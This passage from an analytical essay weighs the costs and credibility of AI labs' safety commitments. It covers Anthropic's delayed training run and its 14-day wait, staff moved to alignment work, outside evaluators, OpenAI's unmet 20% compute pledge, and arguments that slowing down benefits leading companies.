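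He measures the effect of a stop by how much of its lead a developer loses. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On those figures, a six-week stop would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. According to the same report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all development has sped up at the same rate, a six-week stop now loses as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have lost then.

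Anthropic has postponed only one training run, and the rest of its research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A rival could win customers during the six weeks even if Anthropic's research hardly slows down. But if Lifland is roughly right, the postponement's value for safety depends almost entirely on what Anthropic's security and alignment teams get done before January.

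The 14-day wait may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait that long before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Because the wait recurs with every such model, it is more like the ongoing burden of running checks than a one-time delay would be. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every two months, its capability researchers would spend nearly a quarter of their time working with the previous one.

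Lifland estimates that keeping up the wait while AI gradually takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier company. Under the same model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the legal requirement are highly uncertain, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. They still suggest that a short wait applied to every improvement can slow development more than a single long delay.

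Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on October 26, in which the company told investors that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic made this decision at least five weeks before the essay presented it as a first step towards Amodei's proposed law.

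Outside evaluators could check such promises. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators the kind of access employees have, and the company has begun working with some. Zvi welcomes this but reports that the evaluators are getting less access than promised, partly because AI companies have trade secrets to protect. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and produced an independent estimate of how fast the company's models were improving, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The study did not measure how much Anthropic spends on safety.

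Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banking regulators, to whom Amodei compares these evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. His objection seems right for a company that has decided to cut corners. But evaluators could help a company that is merely neglectful, even without penalties, if they can publish what they find.

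### Staff and computing moved to safety

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related work, according to Rojas. The Week's *Anthropic* puts the company's workforce at about 5,300, so this is roughly 2% of its staff, but a larger share of the people who build its models. If each employee costs $1 million a year (a guess), the total is about $100 million a year, a small sum for a company that spent $18.8 billion on computing in nine months. The larger loss is the capability research these people would otherwise have done. Because experienced engineers are hard to replace, the move may be a more serious sacrifice than the money suggests.

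OpenAI's comparable figure is a share of its computing. Mark Chen of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that 5 to 10% had moved to safety. If that figure includes monitoring, and monitored inference made up half of OpenAI's computing, monitoring alone could account for the whole shift. If it covers only alignment research, OpenAI's spending on monitoring is additional.

OpenAI had made a larger-sounding promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team working on how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, whose essays on the alignment tax were discussed earlier, led the team with Ilya Sutskever. Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly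 turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%.

The pledge was a share of the computing that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and it left unclear how much the team would get each year. Chen's figure is a share of a much larger total. If OpenAI's computing has grown tenfold since the pledge, 5% of it today equals half of everything the company had then. OpenAI may therefore be devoting far more computing to safety than it once promised, even though the percentage is lower. But the public learned that the pledge had failed only because people on the team knew what they had asked for and were willing to talk. When a general shift of 5 to 10% is spread over many projects, no single group has the same reason to notice a shortfall.

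### Whether slowing down serves the leading companies

Some critics doubt that these payments are sacrifices. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, argues that most business customers don't use the newest models. Training those models costs billions of dollars, so a developer preparing to sell shares can earn more by selling what it already has. She adds that a slowdown invites regulation, which would hurt the cheaper open-weight and Chinese models that undercut the leading companies. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, similarly doubts that spending billions on a race for the most capable model is the best sales pitch.

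Mikhailov's first point is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. PYMNTS cites data showing that the top 1% of businesses supply the vast majority of AI companies' enterprise revenue. Those businesses may be the ones that want the newest model and would switch to get it. Minyang Jiang, of the lending company Credibly, told PYMNTS that pulling back would let competitors that keep going gain ground. Anthropic's expensive short-term computing contracts in the third quarter also don't suggest that it is trying to save money by slowing down. Commentators quoted by The Week expect it to spend the proceeds of its share sale on more computing.

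The point about regulation is stronger. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed, and Tech Trenches notes that a company with that much money can easily afford government testing, outside evaluators and a 60-to-90-day waiting period. A smaller company trying to catch up would face the same costs with far less money. Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small developers but not a challenger close to reaching it.

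Karpf goes further and argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, noting that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share listing. But a company can profit from a measure that also makes its models safer, and the listing shows only that Amodei would not give up everything for caution. The charge of self-interest also fits slowing down better than it fits monitoring and human review. Slowing down can save a developer training costs, whereas monitoring and review save money only if they prevent an incident, and customers rarely see them. A company that wanted only good publicity would have more reason to announce a pause than to pay for monitoring year after year.

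Anthropic's share price is very weak evidence that caution pays. The shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's essay. At a company value of around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $180 billion or more, far too much for a six-week change to one training schedule to explain. The prospectus had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The company had been worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, less than two weeks earlier, so the price was already unstable. According to Tech Trenches, the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy it. Tech Trenches still concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but one day's price can't show that, because heavy buying for other reasons could have hidden a fall caused by the delay.
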